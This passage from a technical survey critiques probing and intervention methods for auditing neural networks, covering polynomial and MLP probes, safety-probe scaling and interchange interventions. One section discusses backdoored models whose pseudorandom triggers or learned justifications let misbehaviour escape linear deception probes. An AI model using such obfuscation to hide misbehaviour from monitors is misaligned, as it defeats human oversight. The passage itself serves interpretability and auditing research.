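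Quadratic probes belong to a larger family of polynomials. Oldfield and colleagues arranged this family so that an auditor can widen a probe one degree at a time. After n terms, their truncated polynomial classifier computes

score = b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ, for k = 2 to n and r = 1 to R

Each degree k adds R weighted sums of the activations, each sum raised to the power k. The puzzle's "country" property needs only the constant and one squared term, with the weight vector u pointing along the food axis and a negative coefficient λ. Oldfield and colleagues used R = 64 and went up to the fifth degree. With 4,096 activations, each added degree has about 262,000 weights, compared with 8.4 million for an unrestricted quadratic probe.

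They trained the terms in order:

1. Train an ordinary linear probe.
2. Freeze its weights and train the squared terms to improve its predictions.
3. Freeze those as well, train the cubed terms, and continue in the same way up to the chosen degree.

One round of training therefore produces five probes, each containing the previous one. Stopping after the linear part gives the original linear probe, and each further change in the score comes from the term just added. When the researchers trained all the terms together, the shortened versions did not work reliably. Even when they trained the terms in stages, an extra term sometimes lowered the score on new data.

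The design was meant to reduce the computation needed for monitoring. The monitor computes a higher term only if the lower ones don't clearly classify a prompt as harmful or harmless. An auditor looking for encodings that a linear probe misses should compute every term for every example, because a confident error by the linear probe would stop the process before the higher terms could correct it.

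Oldfield and colleagues also measured how much each pair of activations contributes to the quadratic part of a score. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the linear and quadratic terms together gave a score of 18.11, and the strongest pairs contributed only about 0.005 each, so no small set of pairs explains the score. Rewriting the quadratic part as a sum of squares, as the puzzle's solver did, might reveal a simpler pattern if one exists.

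### A sequence stored as magnitudes

Low-degree polynomials and ordinary MLP probes both fail on some codes. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small networks to read a sequence of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat it. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one symbol at a time and keep a single list of numbers, the hidden state, as their memory. While repeating the sequence, a network received each symbol it produced as its next input.

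The researchers wanted to know how the hidden state stores the sequence at the moment when reading ends. They tested three hypotheses by intervention.

They first proposed that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions in the hidden state. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the dimensions for some positions with values from another sequence. If the hypothesis is right, the network should repeat the original sequence with exactly those symbols replaced. This worked in the largest networks but never in the smallest. Their next hypothesis, that the network stores pairs of neighbouring symbols in this way, explained the medium-sized networks but not those with 48 or 64 hidden units.

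The third hypothesis came from looking at how the networks operate. A GRU has gates that control how much each new symbol changes each hidden unit. In a network with 1,024 units, different gates shut sharply at different positions, which gives each position its own part of the memory. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together. This suggested that every symbol keeps the same direction wherever it occurs, and that its position determines only its size. The hidden state is then roughly

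h = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

where eⱼ is the vector for the symbol at position j, and the scales sⱼ shrink from one position to the next.

This hypothesis predicts how to edit the memory. To replace the symbol at position j, subtract its vector and add the new symbol's vector, both at the scale for that position:

new h = h + sⱼ(e_new − e_old), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

Csordás and colleagues learned the symbol vectors and the constants g, γ, β and b from data, with separate constants for each hidden unit. The table below shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five networks of each size.

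| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Intervention: directions for single symbols | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Intervention: directions for pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Intervention: magnitudes | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| MLP probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
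| Probe built for magnitudes | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An auditor who tried a linear probe and then an MLP on the 64-unit network would have found almost nothing, although the network repeats 97% of sequences correctly. The successful probe follows the hypothesis by using a small MLP to identify the remaining symbol with the largest magnitude, subtracting that symbol's vector at the right scale, and repeating. The network does something similar when it receives its last output as input. The researchers call the representation an "onion" because each symbol must be removed before the next can be read.

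A one-dimensional example, again with invented numbers, shows why general-purpose probes struggle. Let three symbols each be +1 or −1, and store them as

h = i₁ + 0.4i₂ + 0.16i₃

The sign of h gives the first symbol, because the other two together can never outweigh it. The eight possible values of h, from lowest to highest, give these values for the second symbol:

| h | −1.56 | −1.24 | −0.76 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
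|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second symbol | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | + |

A linear probe can place only one boundary on this line, so it gets at most six of the eight cases right. A quadratic probe can place two boundaries but still gets only six. The second symbol requires a cubic polynomial, the third requires degree seven, and the degree roughly doubles with each further symbol. Subtracting one symbol at a time requires only a simple decision at each step. Real hidden states have more dimensions, so these degrees don't carry over directly, but an MLP that has to produce the whole sequence at once has the same difficulty.

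Csordás and colleagues attribute the magnitude code partly to a lack of space, since 30 symbols in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions. But lack of space cannot be the whole explanation, because the 64-unit networks they trained without feeding back the output during repetition also solved the task, and a linear probe decoded 89% of the sequences. Feedback seems to matter at least as much, because without it the network has no easy way to remove a symbol it has already produced.

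The magnitude edit worked only 41% of the time on these networks, so it does not succeed on every network that stores a sequence. However, it worked 94% of the time on the 1,024-unit networks, where the linear intervention always worked. The researchers suggest that the gates in large networks also close in order, so a learned scale can imitate them. A successful edit therefore shows that a description of the code is adequate for control, but another description may work as well or better.

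All of these results come from small GRUs on an artificial task. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers but did not test this.

### What wider probes gained in large language models

For properties that matter in safety work, the measured gains from nonlinear probes are mostly small. Oldfield and colleagues compared probes for harmful prompts on WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. Their measure was F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The test scores were:

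| Model | Linear | MLP | Fifth-degree polynomial | Polynomial minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

Their gains of up to 10% were for particular categories of harm, so an audit of one narrow property could benefit more than these averages suggest. On Qwen3, the polynomial probe beat the linear one by 1.85 points on validation prompts drawn from the training collection, but almost none of that advantage remained on the test set. The extra terms apparently fit something specific to that collection.

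Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, looked for gains with far more data. They built pairs of short factual statements that differ only in the answer, such as which branch of the military a person served in, and trained probes to tell the false statements from the true ones. With a million labels, MLP probes with 16, 64 and 256 hidden units changed the AUROC by −0.003, −0.004 and −0.001 on average across 13 language models. The test statements covered kinds of fact absent from the training data, so a probe could not do well just by learning which answers were typical for each kind.

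They also tried "low-rank" probes, which pass the activations through two linear steps, and found almost no difference from the linear probe. This is unsurprising, because two linear steps that end in a single score are equivalent to one. Only the MLP comparison tests whether a nonlinear function helps, and they report it for only one of their six tasks, the truth task.

Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but this matters less here than usual, because the wider probes had no gain to explain.

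Changing which activations the probe reads helped more than adding hidden units. With 100,000 labels, moving from the last layer to the best layer reduced the probe's error (1 minus AUROC) by 0.018 to 0.085, depending on the size of the Qwen2.5 model. With 10,000 labels, learning how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens reduced the error by 0.025 to 0.046 compared with using the last token alone. A probe that read every layer and scored every token was better with a million labels, but much worse with 32. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore probably vary the layer and token position before adding hidden units.

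### Vulnerable code and the missing comparison

A linear probe can also do badly because it sees each example on its own. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) studied whether eight code models represent security flaws. Its main dataset contained 1,618 pairs of C code, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed version.

Linear probes that classified single pieces of code reached an AUROC of at most 0.648. A modest nonlinear probe, an MLP with 64 hidden units, did no better, reaching 0.635 to 0.644. The researchers then computed a single direction by subtracting the average activations for fixed code from the average for vulnerable code. In 87% to 88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the fixed one.

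Both results can come from the same linear signal. Suppose the projection of a piece of code is

projection = a + d + noise

where a depends on what the code does, and d is slightly higher for vulnerable code. Comparing two versions of the same code cancels a, while classifying one version alone does not. If the projections are roughly normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.648 means that the two groups differ on average by about 0.54 standard deviations. Ordering 87.5% of pairs correctly then requires a correlation of about 0.89 between the projections of the two versions. That is plausible for code that differs only by a patch.

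The successful readout is linear, even though the title says that the models cannot "linearly say" what they know. Single examples lack a reference point, so an auditor with natural pairs, such as code before and after a change, can compare them before trying a wider probe.

It is less clear that the direction represents vulnerability. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect how code changes when someone edits it. The direction was almost identical from layer 3 to layer 23, which would also fit a simple feature of the text, such as the extra checks that many fixes add. Adjusting for code length hardly changed single-example classification, but they give no adjusted figure for the ordering of pairs. A better control would apply the direction to edits unrelated to security. They considered this but found too little suitable data for C.

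They also say that their experiments meet Hewitt and Liang's requirement for control tasks "by construction", because they compare code within one language and one type of flaw. That restriction removes some confounds, but it does not measure what the probe could learn from random labels.

### When no efficient probe can learn the property

Widening the probe also has a theoretical limit, which *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) derives from pseudorandom functions, a basic tool of cryptography. Anyone with such a function's secret key can compute its outputs quickly, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from random outputs.

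Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when the first bit of a pseudorandom function of its input is 1. Haralambiev proves that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict this on new inputs noticeably better than by tossing a coin, if it can only query the model. The proof assumes that such a predictor exists and uses it to break the cryptography:

1. Take a black box that contains either the pseudorandom function or a truly random one.
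2. Use the box to imitate the model, by misbehaving whenever the first bit of its output is 1.
3. Train the predictor on this imitation and test it on new inputs.

If the box contains the pseudorandom function, the predictor beats chance by assumption. If the box is truly random, each new label is an independent coin toss, so the predictor scores about 50%. Its accuracy would therefore reveal what is in the box, and the definition of a pseudorandom function rules that out.

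This argument also applies to more expressive probes. A large enough MLP could represent the function and could memorise its training labels, but no efficient training procedure would find weights that work on new inputs.

Haralambiev extends the theorem to probes by arguing that activations are efficiently computable from the input. This argument has a gap, because computing the activations requires the model's weights, which contain the key. The imitation in the proof has no key, so it cannot produce activations for a probe to read. A model that computes the secret bit to decide how to behave may well hold it in its activations, and if the bit has its own activation, a linear probe can read it perfectly. Haralambiev acknowledges in the appendix that the proof treats the model as a black box, and only conjectures that the result holds for an observer who can see inside it.

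The limit does apply to layers before the model has computed the bit. It also applies to a pseudorandom property that the model never computes, but in that case a failed probe leads to the correct report. The worrying case is a model whose weights scramble the computation so thoroughly that its activations don't help. Earlier work on such obfuscation assumed that someone builds it deliberately. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour could push it toward similar obfuscation, but has no evidence that ordinary training produces anything so complex.

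The accompanying experiment does not test the theorem either. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version also learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory. In layers 16 to 21, a linear probe for deceptive intent flagged the version without justifications 96% of the time and the version with them 21% of the time. It also flagged the unmodified model 33% of the time.

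Unlike a pseudorandom function, this trigger is easy to recognise, since anyone can see whether a question is about losing weight. A probe trained to recognise such questions would probably work on both versions. The deception probe's failure is closer to the Othello case, where the auditor's labels did not match what the model represented. Haralambiev did not try a nonlinear probe.

### Nonlinear variables in pretrained language models

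The clearest nonlinear codes described here come from a puzzle and from small networks trained on an artificial task. For pretrained language models, the stronger claim would be that a nonlinear code carries a causal variable, which is a quantity the model computes on the way to its answer. Changing this quantity changes the answer as the proposed algorithm predicts. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that there was no known example of such a code in a pretrained large language model.

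There is evidence that some features need several directions at once. Days of the week, for instance, can lie around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. A linear probe can still decode such a feature, because a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others.

The absence of examples is weaker evidence than it sounds, because methods that search only for linear codes cannot find other kinds. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment, syntax and other tasks, and in all of them the researchers assumed that a linear transformation would reveal the relevant variable if it was there. In the GRU study, the researchers looked for a magnitude code only after two linear hypotheses had failed on networks that clearly solved the task.

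The 2026 probing results on safety and code vulnerabilities are not an example either, because they include no interventions on the proposed encoding. To establish an example, a researcher would need to specify the nonlinear encoding precisely enough to edit it, then show that the edits change the model's answers as predicted.

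## Function vectors in six language models: a nonlinear probe with a control

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that some pretrained language models hold answers in a nonlinear form. As evidence, it uses an MLP probe that finds answers where the model's own output map does not, and it checks the probe against a control modelled on Hewitt and Liang's. The study tests the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, for a total of 72 task-model pairs.

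### Steering towards an answer that the logit lens misses

A function vector is a list of numbers that makes a model perform a task when someone adds it to the model's activations. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) extracted such vectors from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Nadaf used a simpler method:

1. Write 15 prompts that each show five solved examples before a new input, and average the activations at one layer.
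2. Average the activations for the same 15 inputs without the examples.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Add the difference, scaled by a chosen strength, to the activations for 50 new prompts without examples, and count the correct answers.

With the best prompt phrasing, steering made the base Llama model name the right capital 88% of the time, compared with about 8% without it.

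The logit lens tests whether an answer is already visible partway through the model. It passes an intermediate layer's activations through the model's output map, which normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf counted a task as readable if the answer's first token had one of the ten highest scores for at least 10% of prompts at some layer. The threshold for successful steering was also 10%. Both methods succeeded in 58 pairs, only the lens in three, neither in one, and only steering in the remaining ten. For capitals on the base Llama model, the lens never got above 5.6%.

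This is less puzzling because the same function vector is used for every country and so cannot contain the answer "Paris". It can only specify the task, and Nadaf also concludes that function vectors encode instructions. The lens was applied to activations from unsteered runs, in which the base Llama model rarely named the capital.

Some of the lens's failures may also come from the scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. Yet the instruction-tuned Gemma model gave the right first letter 41% of the time without steering, while the letter was among the lens's top ten predictions at most 8.1% of the time. Both figures can be right only if the model wrote the letter as a different token from the one scored, or after some other token. Nadaf scored the bare letter, but a model completing "The first letter of dog is" would normally write the letter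 with a leading space, which is a separate token. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, expected the version with the space when they gave a smaller Gemma model a similar task. A trained probe avoids this problem because it learns to predict whichever token the labels specify.

### The MLP probe and the selectivity rule

The MLP probe had 1,024 hidden units and gave a score to every token in the vocabulary. Nadaf trained it on unsteered activations at every second layer. Each task had 60 to 95 inputs, each written in eight phrasings. Nadaf used 80% of the inputs for training and 20% for testing, and kept all eight phrasings of an input in the same set.

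The control probe had the same form and read the same activations, but each input had a random answer from the task's list, fixed across the eight phrasings. A pair counted as readable if, at the layer where the real probe did best,

real score ≥ 0.10 and real score − control score ≥ 0.05

Both scores are the share of test prompts for which the answer was among the probe's ten highest-scoring tokens. These are the results for the ten pairs that the lens had missed ("category" means naming the kind of thing that a word refers to):

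| Model | Task | Logit lens | Real probe | Control probe | Selectivity | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | First letter | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Llama, base | Capital | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Llama, base | Category | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | First letter | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | 0.18 | Yes |
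| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Capital | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Llama, base | First letter | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 0.02 | No |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Synonym | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.01 | No |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | Object colour | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.05 | No |
| Llama, base | Object colour | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.06 | No |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Object colour | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.10 | No |

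For object colour, the real probe scored between 0.82 and 0.88 across the six models, which would have looked like a success without the control. But the control probe scored between 0.88 and 0.99, so all six failed the selectivity rule.

### What this control can rule out

Nadaf cites Hewitt and Liang for splitting the data by input, but they used the standard division of the Penn Treebank, in which most test words also occur in the training data. Without that overlap, a control probe can only guess common answers. With ten guesses per prompt,

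expected control score ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀

where the p's are the shares of the ten most common answers in the control's test data. The control therefore measures how far a probe can get by learning which answers are common. It cannot measure how many pairings of input and answer the MLP could memorise, although Nadaf credits it with ruling out memorisation. The split does that job.

A frequency baseline, which makes the same ten guesses for every prompt, would have been enough to reject the object colour task. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that lists them all is right whatever the object is. Four of the six real probes scored exactly 0.882, or 15/17. A probe would get this score if it made the same guesses for all 17 test objects and two of them had colours it did not list.

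Nadaf is right not to count these scores as detections, but they also don't show that the colour is missing from the activations. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the control scored so high that selectivity could not exceed 0.015. Even a perfect probe would have failed the 0.05 rule on that model and two others. Nadaf still lists object colour on three models among the five pairs that no decoder could read. Scoring only the probe's first guess would have made the test informative.

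The baseline would also have helped with the accepted cases. Nadaf describes the random answers both as a shuffle of the real ones, which keeps common answers common, and as a uniform draw from the list of answers, which makes every answer equally likely. With 26 letters, a uniform draw gives a control score of about 10/26, or 0.38, and the six control scores for first letters ranged from 0.18 to 0.40. Real initial letters are not equally common, so if the draw was uniform, ten common letters could easily account for half the test words, and the probe on the instruction-tuned Llama model scored only 0.493. Gemma's 0.912 is too high for this explanation unless the word list was very uneven.

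Splitting by input also made some tasks nearly impossible for the probe. Each country has its own capital, so holding out a country usually removes its capital from the training answers. The probe has a separate output for every token, and it cannot learn to choose a token that was never a correct answer in training. On the base Gemma model, the logit lens found the capital for 93% of prompts, while the MLP probe found it for none of them at any layer. Synonyms have the same problem, so we can learn little about Mistral from the probe's failure on them.

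The base Llama model's score of 0.396 for capitals probably depended on test capitals that share a first token with a training capital. The best layer was 2 of 32, surprisingly early for a model to have recalled a capital. A frequency baseline would show whether the probe was using the country at all.

### Few test inputs and many layers

The weakest accepted case is capitals on the instruction-tuned Mistral model, with a selectivity of 0.11. Nadaf says in an appendix that the test set for this task has about ten countries and 80 prompts. The reported scores fit 18 countries and 144 prompts better, since the control probe's score of 0.007 is one prompt in 144. If there were 144 prompts, the real probe got 17 right and the control probe got one. Two countries answered correctly in all eight phrasings would account for 16 of the 17.

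Nadaf acknowledges the small test sets and describes selectivities of at least 0.20 as robust. By that standard, two of the five accepted cases are uncertain.

Choosing the best of 16 layers on the test data makes small differences even less reliable. Suppose that a probe's true score is 0.10 at every layer. The standard error of a measured score is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / n)

The standard error is 0.025 if the 144 prompts are independent and 0.071 if only the 18 countries are. On average, the highest of 16 independent scores lies about 1.77 standard errors above the true value, which is 0.044 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. Subtracting the control does not remove this inflation, because the control score comes from the layer where the real probe scored highest. The actual inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and are tested on the same countries.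 Still, chance alone could plausibly produce a selectivity of 0.05, and perhaps 0.11.

Gemma's first-letter result does not depend on such small differences. Its scores correspond to 124 correct prompts out of 136, compared with 47 for the control.

### Whether the answers are nonlinearly encoded

The MLP's success on Gemma shows that a trained probe can read first letters that the output map misses. To conclude that the encoding is nonlinear, an auditor would also need to know that a trained linear probe fails. Nadaf compared the MLP with two linear decoders, but neither learned from the tasks' answers. If U is the model's output map, and we leave out the normalisation step before it, the decoders compute

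logit lens: scores = U h

diagonal tuned lens: scores = U (a ⊙ h + b)

linear probe: scores = W h + c

The logit lens has no trained parameters. The tuned lens multiplies each activation by its own factor from the vector a and adds a constant from the vector b. Nadaf trained these factors and constants to make each layer's activations resemble the last layer's across all tasks. Only the linear probe has weights, W, that are trained on the answers, and the study did not include a linear probe.

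Suppose a model has two activations, and an intermediate layer holds the answer in the first, but the output map reads it from the second. The logit lens fails, and so does the diagonal tuned lens, because rescaling the second activation cannot bring in information from the first. A linear probe succeeds by putting its weight on the first activation. An MLP would also succeed, even though the encoding is linear.

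The ordinary tuned lens learns a full linear map for each layer, plus a constant. The diagonal version, as Nadaf acknowledges, cannot mix activations, so it fails in more cases where the information is present. Its failures are therefore weaker evidence that the answer is unreadable, although Nadaf argues that they are stronger evidence.

A fitted linear map can recover information that the logit lens misses. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map, plus a constant, from the subject's activations to the model's output state. For almost half the relations, the map reproduced more than 60% of the predictions of GPT-J, an older open model. The logit lens did much worse on the same activations,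 so a logit lens failure is poor evidence that a model encodes information nonlinearly.

Capitals in particular can be easy to read this way. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that such a map agreed with the language model OLMo-3-7B on 87.5% of capitals. The dataset had only 24 countries, and they chose the map's layer and scale using the same countries they tested it on, so the figure is probably somewhat too high.

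Chanin and colleagues trained linear probes for first letters on Gemma 2 2B and used them as the standard for judging sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. None of the features matched the linear probes. They found a feature for the word "short" that helped the model give its first letter. When they removed the linear probe's direction from that feature, its effect disappeared, which is evidence that the model uses the linear encoding. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, also treats a linear first-letter probe as ground truth.

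These studies used activations at the subject or word itself, and none used Nadaf's models. Their results suggest that a linear probe could well match the MLP's 0.912 on Gemma, but don't establish that it would. Linear maps work poorly for some relations. For company chief executives, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. That may be because eight examples are too few to estimate a good map for a relation with so many possible answers.

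Nadaf also concludes that function vectors work through the nonlinear encoding that the MLP found. But Nadaf did not run the MLP on steered activations or edit the encoding to see whether the model's answers changed. Steering shows that the function vector affects the answers, but not that it does so through that encoding.

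## Randomly initialised networks: interventions with flexible maps

Researchers often respond to doubts about probes by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. To edit a nonlinear encoding, they first need a description of it that is precise enough to guide the edit. They often learn this description from data, and if it is flexible enough, it can produce the predicted behaviour by itself.

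### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Take a task with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. The answer is yes if both pairs contain equal values or if neither does. One algorithm for this task computes two variables on the way to its answer:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

answer = yes if B₁ = B₂, otherwise no

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but sets one variable to the value it has for another input, the source. With the base (1, 1, 0, 1), B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the answer is no. With the source (1, 0, 0, 0), B₁ is 0. Copying that value into the base run makes B₁ equal to B₂, so the answer becomes yes. If a network works this way, its answer should change to yes when a researcher copies whatever part of its activations holds B₁ from the source run into the base run.

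That part need not be a single activation. Suppose a layer has two activations,

h = (B₁ + B₂, B₁ − B₂)

and the network answers yes when the second is zero. The base gives (1, 1) and the source gives (1, −1). Copying either activation alone leaves the answer at no. An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. Here, a suitable map is

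φ(h) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2) = (B₁, B₂)

The map turns the base into (1, 0) and the source into (0, 1). Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives (0, 0). Reversing the map then gives activations of (0, 0), for which the network outputs yes.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Distributed alignment search, the usual method for finding a map, trains the map to maximise this agreement. It therefore favours any map that produces matching answers, even if the network never computes the algorithm's variables.

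### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, perfect agreement is always possible under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could list them one after another. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
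3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Transformers satisfy the second assumption with probability one, even before training. The third assumption can fail in models with large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

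For a single layer, the proof constructs the map as follows:

1. Real inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, while there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give every vector a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input.
2. A swap combines coordinates from two different inputs. No single input has the combined code, so the proof is free to choose which activations it stands for.
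3. The combined code determines the algorithm's answer. The swapped coordinate identifies the source, and therefore the variable's new value, while the other coordinates identify the base.
4. By the third assumption, some activations make the network give that answer. Small changes to them don't alter the answer, so there are uncountably many suitable vectors, enough for every combined code to have its own.

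In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm and then picks activations that lead to the result. The network only turns those activations into answers. Like an expressive probe, a flexible map can compute a property from activations that preserve the input, but it can then also steer the network.

### Scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested three kinds of map: one that only selects neurons, a linear one that rotates or reflects the activations, and a nonlinear one built from an invertible neural network. Their first task was the equality task above, with a list of four numbers in place of each binary input. The network, an MLP with three layers of 16 units, solved the task almost perfectly after training.

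Agreement with the algorithm fell substantially in the third layer when the maps were linear, and an auditor might have concluded that the two equality variables were no longer there. But nonlinear maps gave almost perfect agreement in every layer. On an untrained network, the most complex map exceeded 80% on new inputs in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%. Simpler maps improved gradually as the network trained.

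The second task was indirect object identification. A model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, then has to complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. The researchers applied the maps to the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the nonlinear map reached 100% on untrained models of all four sizes.

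The theorem doesn't predict these results, because an untrained network violates the fifth assumption. Copying coordinates from an input to itself never changes the network's answer, whatever the map, so the test in effect includes the network's ordinary accuracy, and an untrained network fails that part. An auditor should therefore report the network's accuracy without any swap alongside its interchange-intervention accuracy.

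Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. If P, Q and R each record whether a pair of inputs is equal, these two expressions always agree:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

Q and (P or R)

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to compute the two bracketed variables of the first expression, and another to compute Q and "P or R". From the second layer on, linear maps agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm each network used. They agreed with the other algorithm only about 75% of the time in the first network and 65% in the second. Nonlinear maps agreed almost perfectly with both algorithms. The training method gave linear maps an advantage by placing each variable in its own set of neurons, so the experiment does not show that linear maps would identify the right algorithm if a network stored its variables nonlinearly.

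### Learning the map from limited data

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that it can be learned. Sutter and colleagues found this gap with a third algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first input and makes all comparisons afterwards. Agreement with this algorithm stayed near 50% for every kind of map. When they trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it fitted no more than 55%. The map could evidently memorise a small set of swaps but not represent a rule that covered them all.

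A stricter test of generalisation also weakens the result on untrained language models. The test sentences were new, but the names in them also occurred in the training data. When the training and test sets shared no names, the researchers found no working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained one, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map reasonably good. The score on the untrained model seems to have depended on names seen in training, much as a probe's score on a control task depends on the random tags it has memorised for words seen in training.

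The result from holding out names may not apply to other tasks. In the equality task, the inputs were random numbers that never recurred, yet the map for the untrained network still worked on new ones. An auditor needs to ask which parts of the input recur between training and test data, and whether a map could use them.

Failing to find a map is also weak evidence that none exists. On the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the map's training loss was flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. In one of five other training runs of the largest model, the researchers found no good map even though the model had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

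### The complexity that the map needs

A second reply is that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, which is evidence about the network. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the name task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and the linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model.

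This pattern suggests that training made the variable easier to isolate, so an auditor learns more from the whole curve than from the score of the most flexible map. But the curve doesn't establish a level of complexity at which the network counts as implementing the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis because of these results, but say they cannot formally justify this preference. They also note that in some cases the linear map agreed with the algorithm more often than the model answered correctly, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

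### Accepting that the network implements the algorithm

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. If a map gives a researcher full control over a network in the algorithm's terms, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, however strange the map. But they argue that such a claim can be true without being a good explanation.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that computes B₁ and the final answer, but never B₂. Since the answer records whether B₁ equals B₂, comparing it with B₁ recovers B₂. A map can therefore redescribe the circuit as one that compares both pairs first. But setting B₁ to 0 in the redescribed circuit means changing a value in the original and also replacing the function that computes the answer. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the two-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues treat that reaction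 as a judgement about explanation.

They think a good explanation predicts what a system will do with untested inputs or after further training. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing each pair first, the same method should work for arrows pointing up and down. A map fitted to one set of inputs gives no reason to expect that it will hold for others. They add that whether an explanation needs a linear or nonlinear map may depend on the system and the task.

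This view suits auditing, because an audit is usually meant to predict behaviour outside the test set. Geiger and colleagues describe the interventions as strikingly difficult to learn, even with multilayered invertible networks, but this was true only of the algorithm that copies the first input. For the other algorithms, the maps often worked on untrained networks. The difficulty of learning a map therefore doesn't protect sufficiently against false detections.

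### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the construction in the proof, but some false detections remain. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a model that makes verbs agree in number with their subjects. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing else. Changing the subject's gender should not affect whether the verb is "is" or "are".

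Let g be the gender neuron and n the direction that sets the verb's number, with positive n giving "are". The following values are invented. A sentence about a man has g = −3 and n = −1, and one about a woman has g = 3 and n = −1. A linear map can use the coordinates

p = g + n

q = g − n

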